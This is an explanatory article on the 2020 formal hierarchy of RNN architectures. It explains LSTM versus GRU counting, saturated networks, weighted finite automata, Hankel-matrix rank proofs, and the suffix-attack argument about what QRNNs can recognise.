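# "A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures" (Merrill, Weiss, Goldberg, Schwartz, Smith and Yahav, ACL 2020)

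## What was known about LSTMs, GRUs and counting by 2019

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, updates a fixed-size vector of numbers called its state. Kinds of RNN differ in how they combine the old state with the new symbol. RNNs were the usual neural model for text until transformers displaced them. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020), by Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, ranks the main kinds by how much memory the state has and by whether a simple type of automaton could compute the same state, a property called rational recurrence. Four of its six authors had already published on the narrower question of which RNNs can count (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav in 2018, and Merrill in 2019). The 2020 paper takes its model of an RNN and its measure of memory from that earlier work.

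### Recognition, and a theorem from 1992

In formal language theory, a language is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet, and a recogniser is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. An RNN becomes a recogniser when a classifier maps its final state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). It recognises a language if the output is 1 for every string in the language and 0 for every other string.

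The standard small example is $a^n b^n$, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A finite automaton cannot recognise this language because it has a fixed number of internal states, so some two runs of a's with different lengths m and n must leave it in the same state. It then either accepts both $a^m b^m$ and $a^n b^m$ or rejects both, though only the first belongs to the language. Adding one counter that goes up on each a and down on each b solves this problem, so the language mainly tests for memory that grows with the input.

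*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks with unlimited precision and time can simulate any Turing machine, and that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal one. A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for each side of the reading head. The proof stores each stack of bits in a single unit as a base-4 fraction q, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. Pushing a 0 changes q to q/4 + 1/4, and pushing a 1 changes it to q/4 + 3/4. To pop, the network multiplies q by 4 and subtracts the top digit. Each push makes the fraction two binary digits longer, and a Turing machine may push without limit, so the unit needs unlimited precision. After reading the whole input, the network keeps running for as long as the Turing machine would, at about four network steps per machine step.

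RNNs in actual use meet neither condition. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) noted that 32-bit arithmetic allows roughly 15 pushes of a 0, and that a practical RNN makes one update per symbol and must answer when the input ends. They asked what different kinds of RNN can recognise under those two limits. Siegelmann and Sontag had pointed out that the activation function also matters, because a network with hard thresholds in place of their sloped function can simulate only a finite automaton.

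### Why an LSTM can add 1 and a GRU cannot

The simplest kind is the Elman RNN, which computes

$$h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the current symbol, $h_t$ is the state, and W, U and b are the learned weights. The tanh function keeps every unit between −1 and 1. A unit could still count in very small steps, but whatever the step size, a long enough string will need more steps than fit in that range.

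The long short-term memory network (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014) add gates, values between 0 and 1 that set how much of a quantity the network keeps, adds or shows. Gates make training on long sequences more stable, and people often treated the two designs as near-equivalents. The LSTM has three gates (f for forget, i for input, o for output) and a second vector c, the memory cell:

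$$f_t=\sigma(U^f h_{t-1}+W^f x_t+b^f)$$
$$i_t=\sigma(U^i h_{t-1}+W^i x_t+b^i)$$
$$o_t=\sigma(U^o h_{t-1}+W^o x_t+b^o)$$
$$\tilde c_t=\tanh(U^c h_{t-1}+W^c x_t+b^c)$$
$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t$$
$$h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid function σ returns a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If f and i are both 1 for one cell, its update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde c_t$. The candidate value $\tilde c_t$ can be +1 after an a and −1 after a b, which makes the cell a counter. The cell holds its value when f is 1 and i is 0, and resets when both are 0. Since tanh(c) is zero exactly when c is zero, the rest of the network can use the visible state $h_t$ to check whether the counter is at zero. All of these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges, where large weights push a gate, and Weiss and colleagues argued that this makes the solution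 fairly easy to reach and keep during training.

The GRU has no separate memory cell, and one gate, z, does the work of two:

$$z_t=\sigma(U^z h_{t-1}+W^z x_t+b^z)$$
$$r_t=\sigma(U^r h_{t-1}+W^r x_t+b^r)$$
$$u_t=\tanh(U^u(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+W^u x_t+b^u)$$
$$h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot u_t$$

The last line is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate u. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the result does too. Keeping the old value in full requires z = 1, which gives u a weight of 0. A GRU therefore cannot add 1 to the old value, and neither can an LSTM whose gates are coupled in the same way (i = 1 − f). A GRU can record the count for a while by dividing a unit by a constant k at every a (z = 1/k, u = 0). But this requires holding a gate precisely at an intermediate value, and the GRU cannot multiply the unit back up, so counting down would need a second unit.

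Weiss and colleagues described the difference in terms of counter machines, which are finite-state machines with a few integer counters that they can raise, lower, reset and test for zero. The machine for $a^n b^n$ has one counter and three states: one for the a's, one for the b's, and one that it enters permanently if an a follows a b. It accepts if it ends in the b state with the counter at zero. With a second counter that goes up on each b and down on each c, a similar machine can recognise $a^n b^n c^n$, which no context-free grammar can generate. Counter machines cannot recognise palindromes, although palindromes are context-free. A machine with k counters and Q states has at most $Q(2n+1)^k$ configurations after n symbols, but a palindrome recogniser must distinguish all $2^n$ possible first halves of length n. An LSTM can imitate counter machines under finite precision, while the GRU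 and the Elman RNN, on this account, remain finite-state.

Weiss and colleagues also considered whether a bounded state could count in another way, such as in binary across several units. They proved that an Elman RNN cannot use the signs of three units as a binary number that goes up on one symbol and down on another. Before the tanh, the two symbols' results differ by the same fixed vector whatever the current state is. From 001, up leads to 010 and down to 000, so the middle unit must be higher after up than after down. From 011, up leads to 100 and down to 010, so the middle unit must be lower after up, which is a contradiction. The proof covers only this encoding and this network. For other cases, they argued less formally that nothing in training on short strings would push a network to learn how to carry into units it has never needed.

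### What the trained networks did in 2018

Training may never produce a weight setting that is possible in theory, so Weiss and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 10 dimensions on $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$. The training examples went up to n = 100 for the first language and n = 50 for the second.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | correct up to n = 256 | accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ for n above 38; rejects $a^n b^n$ for n above 198 |
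| $a^n b^n c^n$ | correct up to n = 100 | accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$; rejects $a^n b^n c^n$ for n above 63 |
| Test accuracy, $a^n b^n$ | 100% | 87.0% |
| Test accuracy, $a^n b^n c^n$ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The length at which each network began to fail is more informative than its accuracy. Each test set held 1,000 strings in which every block's length was n plus a random offset between −2 and 2. If the offsets were uniform and independent, only about one string in five belonged to $a^n b^n$, so rejecting every string would have scored about 80%. For $a^n b^n c^n$, it would have scored about 96%, more than the GRU did. The GRU's failure at n = 39, well inside the range of its training data, is stronger evidence that it had not learned the concept. Plots of the states support this. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the value of one LSTM cell rises steadily and then falls, although the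 network gets that string wrong. No GRU unit shows as clear a pattern.

Gers and Schmidhuber had already reported, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, that LSTM variants were the first RNNs to learn $a^n b^n c^n$. The contrast with the GRU was newer, as was an explanation for it based on the equations. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) reached the same conclusion about the GRU from separate experiments, and suggested that the ability to count might be linked to the LSTM's better results on language tasks.

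The LSTM's counter drifts, however. Past n = 256, the $a^n b^n$ network rejected $a^n b^n$ and accepted $a^n b^{n+1}$ for a while, until the error grew further. Weiss and colleagues traced this to gates that never quite reach 0 or 1. They gave the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98. Its count is off by one after 100 pairs. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained ten single-cell LSTMs on balanced-bracket strings of up to 50 symbols. All ten were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols, but none got a single string of 1,000 symbols right. The first error came at position 917 on average, against 472 for GRUs. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the LSTMs mostly failed just short of the end, because they counted down slightly too fast. The GRUs failed soon after the closing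 brackets began, because their downward steps were larger when the count was high. El-Naggar and colleagues also made a brief inspection of the gates and found fully open or shut ones in only a few networks.

### Saturation and the number of reachable states

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, dealt with the half-open gates by idealising them away. Take a network with weights θ, multiply all the weights by N, and let N grow without bound:

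$$\text{s-}M_\theta(x)=\lim_{N\to\infty}M_{N\theta}(x)$$

In the limit, each sigmoid becomes 0 or 1 and each tanh becomes −1 or 1, so the network is then a discrete machine. Merrill called this the asymptotic network, and in 2020 Merrill and colleagues renamed it the saturated network and marked it with the prefix s-, as in s-LSTM. If the saturated network recognises a language, then for any given length, some finite N gives an ordinary network that correctly classifies every string shorter than that.

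Once the values are discrete, one can count how many different states a network can be in after n symbols. An Elman RNN with k units has at most $2^k$, since each unit is −1 or 1. In a saturated GRU, z is 0 or 1, so a unit either keeps its old value or takes the candidate, which is −1 or 1. It starts at 0 and can therefore only ever hold −1, 0 or 1. That makes at most $3^k$ states, and n does not appear in the formula. A saturated LSTM cell obeys

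$$c_t = a\,c_{t-1}+b,\qquad a\in\{0,1\},\quad b\in\{-1,0,1\}$$

Each step adds at most two values to those an LSTM cell can reach, one above the previous maximum and one below the previous minimum. After n symbols, a cell has at most 2n + 1 possible values, and k cells have at most $(2n+1)^k$ combinations of values. After 2,000 symbols, an LSTM cell therefore has at most 4,001 possible values, while a GRU unit has at most three. Measured in bits, the LSTM's memory grows like log n, while the memory of the GRU and the simple RNN stays constant.

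Saturated Elman RNNs and GRUs therefore recognise exactly the regular languages, which are those that finite automata recognise. Saturated LSTMs also recognise some non-regular languages, but they cannot recognise the language of strings followed by their own reversal, because it needs more than the polynomial number of states they have.

### Bounded networks that count anyway

Merrill then trained networks with only two hidden units as language models, to predict each next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n c$, and got a result that the theory does not predict. Training used n from 5 to 1,000 and testing used n from 2,000 to 2,200. To predict the c at the right moment, a network has to keep count of the a's.

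| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Elman RNN | 100.0% | 49.9% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without noise, the Elman RNN and the GRU counted as well as the LSTM on strings twice as long as those in their training data. This test is more lenient than the accept-or-reject decision of 2018, where one extra b is a failure, because a score of 99.9% on strings of more than 4,000 symbols allows several wrong predictions per string. That leniency does not explain away the result, however, since the Elman RNN's score of 100.0% allows at most two errors, and one is unavoidable because the position of the first b cannot be predicted from the symbols before it.

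A much older study, *Learning to count without a counter* (1995), offers a likely mechanism. Wiles and Elman trained Elman RNNs with two hidden units to predict the symbols of $a^n b^n$ for n up to 11, and one network generalised to n = 18. They found an oscillation where they had expected a unit acting as a counter. As the a's came in, one unit oscillated around a fixed value with shrinking swings. Once the b's began, the other unit's swings grew until they were large enough to signal the end of the string. The size of the shrinking swings encoded the count. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, described related solutions as trajectories "sensitive to slight displacements". A saturated network cannot count in these ways because it has no values between the extremes.

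Such a scheme should also be fragile, and Merrill's second experiment supports this. Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the previous state of the Elman RNN and the GRU, and to the previous cell value of the LSTM. Overall accuracy fell to about 50% for the Elman RNN and the GRU, as the table shows, but did not change for the LSTM. Accuracy on the c alone stayed at 100% for all three, but a network can achieve this without counting. If it got the a's right and then predicted c after every b, it would score about 50% overall and never miss a c.

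The collapse is unsurprising because the bounded networks' counts are so close together. Two thousand counts spaced evenly between −1 and 1 on one unit lie 0.001 apart. Spread over the square that two units span, they are still only about 0.045 apart, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. An LSTM cell moves in steps of about 1. The saturated network is therefore a poor description of what a trained RNN can do without noise, because it misses the fine-grained counting of the bounded networks and overstates the exactness that a trained LSTM usually achieves. It is a much better guide to which solutions survive noise. Merrill drew roughly that conclusion, and suggested that the theory might fit networks trained on natural language, where noise during training helps against overfitting, better than networks trained on clean artificial strings. The 2020 paper likewise adopts saturation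 as an approximation, and trains ordinary networks to test its predictions.

Merrill's result conflicts with the 2018 experiment, in which the GRU failed at n = 39. Merrill conjectured that the training objective was responsible. A recogniser gets one bit of feedback per string, which may be too little to learn from when strings are long, whereas a language model gets feedback at every symbol. The two set-ups differed in other ways too. Merrill's training strings were ten times as long, and his networks had two units instead of ten.

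Evidence from other papers mostly goes against the conjecture. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small networks on balanced brackets by having them predict, at each step, the set of symbols that could come next. The LSTM still did better than the GRU, even with feedback at every symbol. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, after training on up to 50, the median share of strings with every prediction right was 100% for the LSTM, 84.38% for the GRU and 7.19% for the Elman RNN. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, compared training objectives on 18 languages. Training on accept-or-reject labels alone was most often the best choice, and adding a language-modelling objective helped least often. Their experiments included Elman RNNs and LSTMs but no GRUs, and $a^n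 b^n$ was not among the languages. None of these papers compared the same GRU learning $a^n b^n$ as a recogniser and as a language model, which would be the decisive test.

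## The 2020 ranking of network states by memory and rational recurrence

From about 2016, researchers also built RNNs for speed. An LSTM must finish with one symbol before it can start on the next, because its gates depend on the previous state. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues removed that dependence in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). The gates of their QRNN depend only on the last few symbols, so a computer can work out the gates for all positions at once, and only a fast entry-by-entry update remains sequential. The QRNN ran up to 16 times faster than an LSTM and was slightly better at predicting the next word in a standard collection of English text, with a perplexity of 79.9 against 82.0 (lower is better).

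In *Rational Recurrences* (2018), Peng, Schwartz and colleagues then showed that weighted finite automata (WFAs), a simple and much older model, can compute the states of the QRNN and several similar networks exactly. They called such networks rational. They suspected that these networks lack some of the LSTM's power, and hypothesised that LSTMs, GRUs and Elman RNNs are not rational, because an Elman RNN can simulate a Turing machine and a WFA cannot. But that simulation needs the unlimited precision and time of the 1992 theorem, so the question stayed open for realistic networks. In 2020, Merrill and colleagues showed that, for saturated networks, the hypothesis is right for the LSTM and wrong for the GRU and Elman RNN.

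### Weighted automata and the QRNN

A WFA is a finite automaton with a number, or weight, on every transition. Each state also has a starting weight and a final weight. Several paths through the automaton may fit the same string. The score of a path is the product of all the weights along it, and the output for a string is the sum of the scores of its paths.

A weighted finite automaton with two states can compute #a − #b, the number of a's in a string minus the number of b's. Every path starts in $q_0$ and ends in $q_1$. Both states have a loop of weight 1 on every symbol, and the transition from $q_0$ to $q_1$ has weight 1 on an a and −1 on a b. A path can make this transition at any one symbol, so a string has as many paths as symbols. On aab, the three paths score 1, 1 and −1, and the output is their sum, 1.

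Other weights give other functions. If crossing on symbol x has weight u(x) and the loop at $q_1$ has weight f(x), the output after t symbols is

$$c_t=f(x_t)\,c_{t-1}+u(x_t)$$

This has the same form as the update of an LSTM's memory cell, with f as the forget gate and u as the gated input, except that f and u may depend on the symbol but not on $c_{t-1}$. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, writes the calculation for any number of states as $h_t=M_{x_t}h_{t-1}$, with one fixed matrix per symbol, so a WFA is itself a linear RNN.

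For a window of two symbols, the QRNN's equations are

$$z_t=\tanh(W^z_1x_{t-1}+W^z_2x_t)$$
$$f_t=\sigma(W^f_1x_{t-1}+W^f_2x_t)$$
$$i_t=\sigma(W^i_1x_{t-1}+W^i_2x_t)$$
$$o_t=\sigma(W^o_1x_{t-1}+W^o_2x_t)$$
$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot z_t$$
$$h_t=o_t\odot c_t$$

The old state appears only in the update of c, where the network multiplies it by a gate that does not depend on it. Bradbury and colleagues also described versions with i = 1 − f, which cannot count for the same reason a GRU cannot. The 2020 theorems are about the version with a separate input gate.

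Because the gates depend on earlier symbols as well as the current one, the matching WFA needs extra states to remember the window. Peng and colleagues put the number at around $2|\Sigma|^{K-1}$ for each component of the state, where |Σ| is the alphabet size and K is the window length. With 26 letters and a window of three, that is around 1,352 states per component. They therefore described the equivalence as more conceptual than practical.

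An RNN is rationally recurrent if, whatever its weights, each component of its state can be computed by a weighted finite automaton (WFA). Merrill and colleagues used only WFAs that have rational weights and combine them with ordinary addition and multiplication.

### A function that an LSTM can compute and a WFA cannot

One can use a function's Hankel matrix to prove that no WFA computes the function, however many states the WFA has. The matrix is an infinite table with a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and each entry is the function's value on the joined string ps. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that some WFA computes the function if and only if the matrix has finite rank, meaning that finitely many rows generate all the others by addition and scaling.

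After reading a prefix p, a WFA with d states holds d numbers. Reading the suffix s multiplies each number by an amount that depends only on s and adds up the results. Every entry in the table is therefore a sum of d products, each with one factor from the prefix and one from the suffix, so the table has rank at most d. The rank also equals the number of states in the smallest WFA that computes the table, as Merrill (2021) notes in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*.

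Merrill and colleagues applied the theorem to a small change in the counting function. Their function is #a − #b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(#a − #b, 0). With the prefixes ε (the empty string), a, aa and aaa as rows, and ε, b, bb and bbb as columns, plain counting gives the block on the left and the new function gives the block on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-2&-3\\1&0&-1&-2\\2&1&0&-1\\3&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\3&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

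The left block has rank 2 however far one extends it, which fits the two-state WFA above. The right block has rank 3. Its second row has one non-zero entry, and each later row has a non-zero entry one column further along, so none of these rows is a combination of the rows above it. A block of this kind with m rows has rank m − 1. A WFA with d states therefore cannot produce the block with d + 2 rows, so no WFA computes the function.

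An s-LSTM with one memory cell computes it on every string of the form $a^ib^j$. The construction fixes the forget and output gates at 1 and sets the rest as follows, where [x = a] is 1 if the symbol is an a and 0 otherwise:

$$i_t=\sigma\big(N(10h_{t-1}-2[x_t=b]+1)\big)$$
$$\tilde c_t=\tanh\big(N([x_t=a]-[x_t=b])\big)$$
$$c_t=c_{t-1}+i_t\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=\tanh(c_t)$$

As N grows, the input gate goes to 1 if the bracket is positive and to 0 if it is negative. On an a the bracket is at least 1. On a b it is $10h_{t-1}-1$, which is negative only if the old state was 0. The string aabbb gives:

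| Symbol | Old state h | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| a | 0.76 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| b | 0.96 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| b | 0.76 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A plain counter would end at −1. The LSTM stops at 0 because the count itself closes the gate.

On other strings, the cell may differ from max(#a − #b, 0). After baa, for instance, it holds 2, while the function's value is 1. The proof still holds, because the triangular block contains only strings of the form $a^ib^j$, and any function that agrees on those strings has the same block. It also holds whether one takes the cell c or the visible state tanh(c) as the network's state, because this choice changes the numbers below the diagonal but does not make them zero.

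The s-LSTM is therefore not rational, and neither is a general counter machine, which can compute the same function with a test for zero. This result depends on what Merrill and colleagues called counter awareness, the ability to make the next update depend on whether a counter is at zero. An s-LSTM compares its counters with thresholds, such as c ≤ 5, while a classical counter machine tests only for c = 0. In *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, Merrill (2020) proved that counter machines with either kind of test recognise the same languages. He did this by storing a large count as a quotient in the counter and a remainder in the finite state, so that a threshold becomes a test for zero.

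### Counters without a zero test, and networks with constant memory

Merrill and colleagues proved that counter machines without counter awareness are rational, as expected if counter awareness is what takes the LSTM beyond WFAs. The simplest case is a machine whose updates depend only on the current symbol. Raising, lowering, keeping and resetting a counter all have the form $c_t=f(x_t)c_{t-1}+u(x_t)$, with f equal to 0 for a reset and 1 otherwise, so the two-state WFA can already compute the counter. Suppose a counter goes up by 1 on a and resets on c. On aaca, the paths that cross at the first two a's are multiplied by 0 at the c, so only the path that crosses at the last a contributes, giving the correct output of 1.

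The updates may also depend on the machine's finite state. The proof then uses two copies of the machine's transition graph. A path starts in the first copy and follows the machine's moves. At one symbol it crosses to the second copy, with a weight equal to the amount the machine adds to the counter at that symbol. In the second copy, a reset multiplies the path's weight by 0 and every other update multiplies it by 1. Each path's final weight is therefore one addition to the counter, or 0 if a reset follows it, and these weights sum to the counter's value.

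An s-QRNN is a machine of this type. Its gates are 0 or 1 and depend on the last few symbols, which a finite state can store. Its one extra operation, setting a cell directly to 1 or −1, is equivalent to a reset followed by an addition in the same step. The theorem also shows that a rational network can be less limited than a QRNN. For example, a counter that goes up only on b's that follow an odd number of a's is rational, although no fixed window of recent symbols is enough to determine whether the number is odd.

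The remaining networks have no counters. A finite automaton can simulate any network that can reach only a fixed number of configurations. The automaton becomes a WFA if every transition has weight 1 and every state has a final weight equal to the network's output in the matching configuration. Each string then has one path, and its score is the network's output. The s-RNN (the saturated Elman RNN) and the s-GRU are therefore rational. So is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same filters to every short window of the string and keeps each filter's highest value.

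This part of the result goes against the 2018 hypothesis, and it depends heavily on saturation. Merrill and colleagues did not show that an ordinary Elman RNN or GRU, with values between the extremes, is rational. The WFA may also be enormous, as Merrill pointed out in 2021, so a network that is rational in this sense is not necessarily efficient to run as an automaton. A saturated Elman RNN with 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ configurations, and this construction gives the WFA one state for each configuration the network can reach.

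### What WFAs can compute and LSTMs cannot

WFAs can compute the value of a binary string, so they are not simply the weaker model. The two-state counter does this if the crossing has weight 1 on the digit 1 and weight 0 on the digit 0, and the loop at $q_1$ has weight 2 instead of 1. Its output then follows $c_t=2c_{t-1}+x_t$. On 101, the path that crosses at the first digit takes the loop twice and scores 4, the path that crosses at the last digit scores 1, and the sum is 5.

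None of the RNNs in the comparison can do this. The states of Elman RNNs and GRUs stay between −1 and 1. An LSTM or QRNN cell can add at most 1 per symbol, and its forget gate cannot exceed 1, so after n symbols the cell holds at most n. Ten 1s in a row have the value 1,023, but the cell can hold at most 10 after reading them. Unlike the proof about the s-LSTM, this argument also covers ordinary networks with unsaturated gates.

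On its own, the argument is about the size of numbers and not about how much a network remembers. With unlimited precision, a QRNN cell whose forget gate is ½ could store the same digits as a fraction, much as Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores a stack. To compare memory, Merrill and colleagues counted configurations. A model M has space complexity T(n) if

$$\max_\theta\big|\{s_{M_\theta}(x):|x|\le n\}\big|=2^{T(n)}$$

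Here $s_{M_\theta}(x)$ is the minimum information about the model's internal state needed to continue the computation correctly after reading x. T(n) is thus the number of bits needed to distinguish all the configurations the model can reach on strings of up to n symbols, with the weights θ chosen to maximize that number.

The models fall into three classes by how much space their state needs for an input of length n. With constant space, the number of configurations does not depend on n. With space of order log n, it grows like a power of n, which is enough for counters. With space of order n, it grows exponentially, which is enough to store the whole string. For strings of 1,000 symbols, one s-LSTM cell needs only about 11 bits, while the binary WFA needs at least 1,000 because it gives a different value to each of the $2^{1000}$ strings of that length. The WFA can therefore store far more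 than a saturated LSTM, even though its updates cannot depend on what it has stored.

Merrill and colleagues saw in this a chance to build stronger networks that keep the cheap updates of rational ones. Linear RNNs have since gone that way: four-layer versions of two recent designs, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, can compute any WFA, as Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*

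### The full hierarchy

Two appendices extend the ranking to models with other kinds of memory. The first covers the stack RNN, which can push numbers onto a stack and pop them off. Its output is the sum of the stack's contents, weighted 1, ½, ¼ and so on from the top down. If it pushes every binary digit it reads, any two different strings of length n produce different outputs, so it needs space of order n.

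To show that the stack RNN is not rational, the appendix uses one that pushes a 1 on each a and pops on each b. The function it gives for this network, $(1/2)^{\#a-\#b}-1$, is a mistake, because its Hankel matrix has rank 2 and a small WFA can compute it. The conclusion still holds, because popping an empty stack leaves it empty. After $a^ib^j$, the stack therefore holds m = max(i − j, 0) ones, and the output is $2-2^{1-m}$. This is 0 when j is at least i and positive otherwise, so the Hankel matrix has the same triangular pattern as before.

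The second appendix covers self-attention, the central mechanism of transformers. At each position, the network compares a query with a key for every symbol so far and averages the symbols' values, giving more weight to better matches. Saturated attention averages only the best matches, with equal weight. If all the keys are equal, this average gives the proportions of a's and b's, and a further layer can output 0 if the proportions are equal and 1 otherwise. On the strings $a^ib^j$, the Hankel block has 0s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Its rank grows with its size, so saturated self-attention is not rational.

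An attention layer's memory depends on the definition used. In 2019, Merrill counted the whole ordered list of stored vectors, which gives space of order n. The 2020 definition leaves out information that the model cannot use. A single attention layer without positional information can use only how often each symbol has occurred, not the order of the symbols, and these counts take space of order log n. According to the appendix, positional information or further layers might raise this to order n, so the placement does not carry over to full transformers.

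| Model | Space | Rational? | New in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, s-RNN, s-GRU | constant | yes | rationality |
| s-QRNN | log n | yes | space |
| s-LSTM | log n | no | non-rationality |
| General counter machine | log n | no | non-rationality |
| Saturated self-attention (one layer, no positions) | log n | no | both |
| WFA | n | yes, by definition | comparison with RNNs |
| Stack RNN | n | no | non-rationality |

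Models in the same row can differ in which languages they recognise. Unlike the s-RNN and the s-GRU, a saturated CNN cannot recognise every regular language. Merrill showed in 2019 that it cannot recognise the language of strings with exactly one b, because no window covers two b's that are far apart.

The separation of the LSTM from the GRU comes from the state counts of 2019, and the 2020 paper only restates it in bits. The separation of the LSTM from the QRNN is new. Comparing memory could not have separated these two, since both have counters and need space of order log n. But an LSTM can act on its count while it is still reading, whereas a QRNN can only pass the count on. This limitation matters little for max(#a − #b, 0), because a classifier that reads the QRNN's final state could treat a negative count as 0.

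## Language recognition, the training experiments and the September 2020 correction

Because a classifier can make up for some of what a state lacks, Merrill and colleagues also compared the networks by the languages they recognise. They called the classifier a decoder. Their linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the components of the final state h, adds a constant b, and accepts if the result is above 0:

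$$d_1(h)=1\ \text{ if }\ w\cdot h+b>0,\ \text{ and }\ 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The two-layer decoder applies any number of such thresholds to the state and then one more threshold to the results. Both decoders depend only on the state after the last symbol. A second QRNN layer does not count as a decoder, because it uses the states at every position.

### What a threshold adds

An s-QRNN with a linear decoder can recognise the language of all strings with no more a's than b's. One cell c holds #a − #b, and the decoder accepts if 0.5 − c > 0. But the s-QRNN is rational, and no rational network can have the language's indicator function (1 on strings in the language, 0 on all others) as a component of its state, because the function's Hankel matrix contains a triangular block of unlimited rank, much like that of max(#a − #b, 0).

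The language $a^nb^n$ is harder for a linear decoder because it must accept a difference of exactly 0 and reject differences on both sides. Merrill and colleagues proved that no s-QRNN with a linear decoder can recognise it. Suppose the network has a window of k symbols and reads n a's, with n larger than k, followed by a run of b's. After k b's, the window contains nothing else, so every further b causes the same update. For each cell, that update either overwrites the value with a constant or adds a constant. The output gates no longer change either. After m b's, with m at least k, the decoder's weighted sum is therefore

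$$S(m)=\alpha+\beta m$$

for some constants α and β. To recognise the language, the decoder needs S(n) to be positive, while S(n − 1) and S(n + 1) must be 0 or negative. But on a straight line, S(n) is the average of its two neighbours, so it cannot be positive if neither of them is. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses a similar averaging argument to show that some newer networks, whose gates depend only on the input, fail at a small recall task.

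A two-layer decoder solves the problem. An s-QRNN with a window of two symbols can store #a − #b in one cell and count in another how many times an a directly follows a b. The decoder's first layer tests whether the difference is above 0, whether it is below 0, and whether the count is above 0. Its second layer accepts if none of these is true. A second QRNN layer can run the same tests, so a two-layer s-QRNN needs only a linear decoder.

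An s-LSTM needs neither addition, because it can track the difference with two non-negative counts as it reads. On a string $a^ib^j$, one cell holds max(i − j, 0) and another holds max(j − i, 0). The second cell increases on a b only if the first is already at 0, which uses counter awareness. A third cell records whether an a has followed a b. All three values are non-negative, so a single threshold on their sum can check that they are all 0.

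The QRNN's failure with a linear decoder is not a consequence of being rational, since a WFA with the same decoder succeeds. The WFA computes

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0.5-2(\#a-\#b)^2&\text{if }x\text{ has the form }a^ib^j\\-0.5&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is 0.5 on every string in $a^nb^n$ and negative on every other string. As the network reads the b's, the value follows a parabola, which, unlike a straight line, can rise above 0 at one point and then fall again.

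To show that a WFA can compute f, Merrill and colleagues split its Hankel matrix into three parts. One part is the constant −0.5, which has rank 1. The other two cover strings $a^ib^j$ cut into a prefix and a suffix, one for prefixes that contain only a's and the other for prefixes that already contain a b, which leaves only b's in the suffix. The entries in both parts depend on a squared difference, and since $(p-q)^2=p^2-2pq+q^2$ is a sum of three products, each part has rank at most 3. The whole matrix therefore has rank at most 7. The block for the seven strings of up to two symbols has rank 7, so the smallest WFA for f has seven states. A QRNN cell cannot compute the same quadratic because its value can change by only a constant amount on each further b.

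### The suffix attack

A stronger decoder does not always help. Merrill and colleagues extended the language to $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$, where n is at least 1 and Σ\* stands for any string of a's and b's, including the empty one. A string belongs to this language if it starts with a block of a's followed by a block of b's at least as long. They used a method they called the suffix attack to prove that no s-QRNN can recognise this language, whatever decoder it has.

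The simplest case is a QRNN with a window of one symbol, whose gates depend only on the current symbol. Compare these two strings:

- aabbaab, which belongs to the language because it starts with aabb
- aababab, which does not, because only one b follows the first two a's

Both strings contain four a's and three b's, and both end in ab. If a cell's forget gate is 1 on both symbols, the cell only adds, so the order of the symbols does not affect its total. If the gate is 0 on a, the last a erases everything before it, and only a single b follows it in both strings. If the gate is 0 on b, the final b erases everything before it. In every case the cell ends with the same value on both strings, so a decoder that reads only the final state must accept both or reject both.

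For a window of k symbols, the proof uses longer blocks, with j = k + 10:

$$w_1=a^jb^ja^jb^ja^jb^j,\qquad w_2=a^jb^{j-1}a^jb^{j+1}a^jb^j$$

The second string is the first with one b moved from the first block of b's to the second. All the blocks are longer than the window, so the move changes the order of the windows but not how often each occurs. Every window that could cause a cell to be overwritten occurs again in the shared ending $b^ja^jb^j$. Cells that are overwritten therefore end with the same value for both strings, and so do cells that only add, although only $w_1$ belongs to the language.

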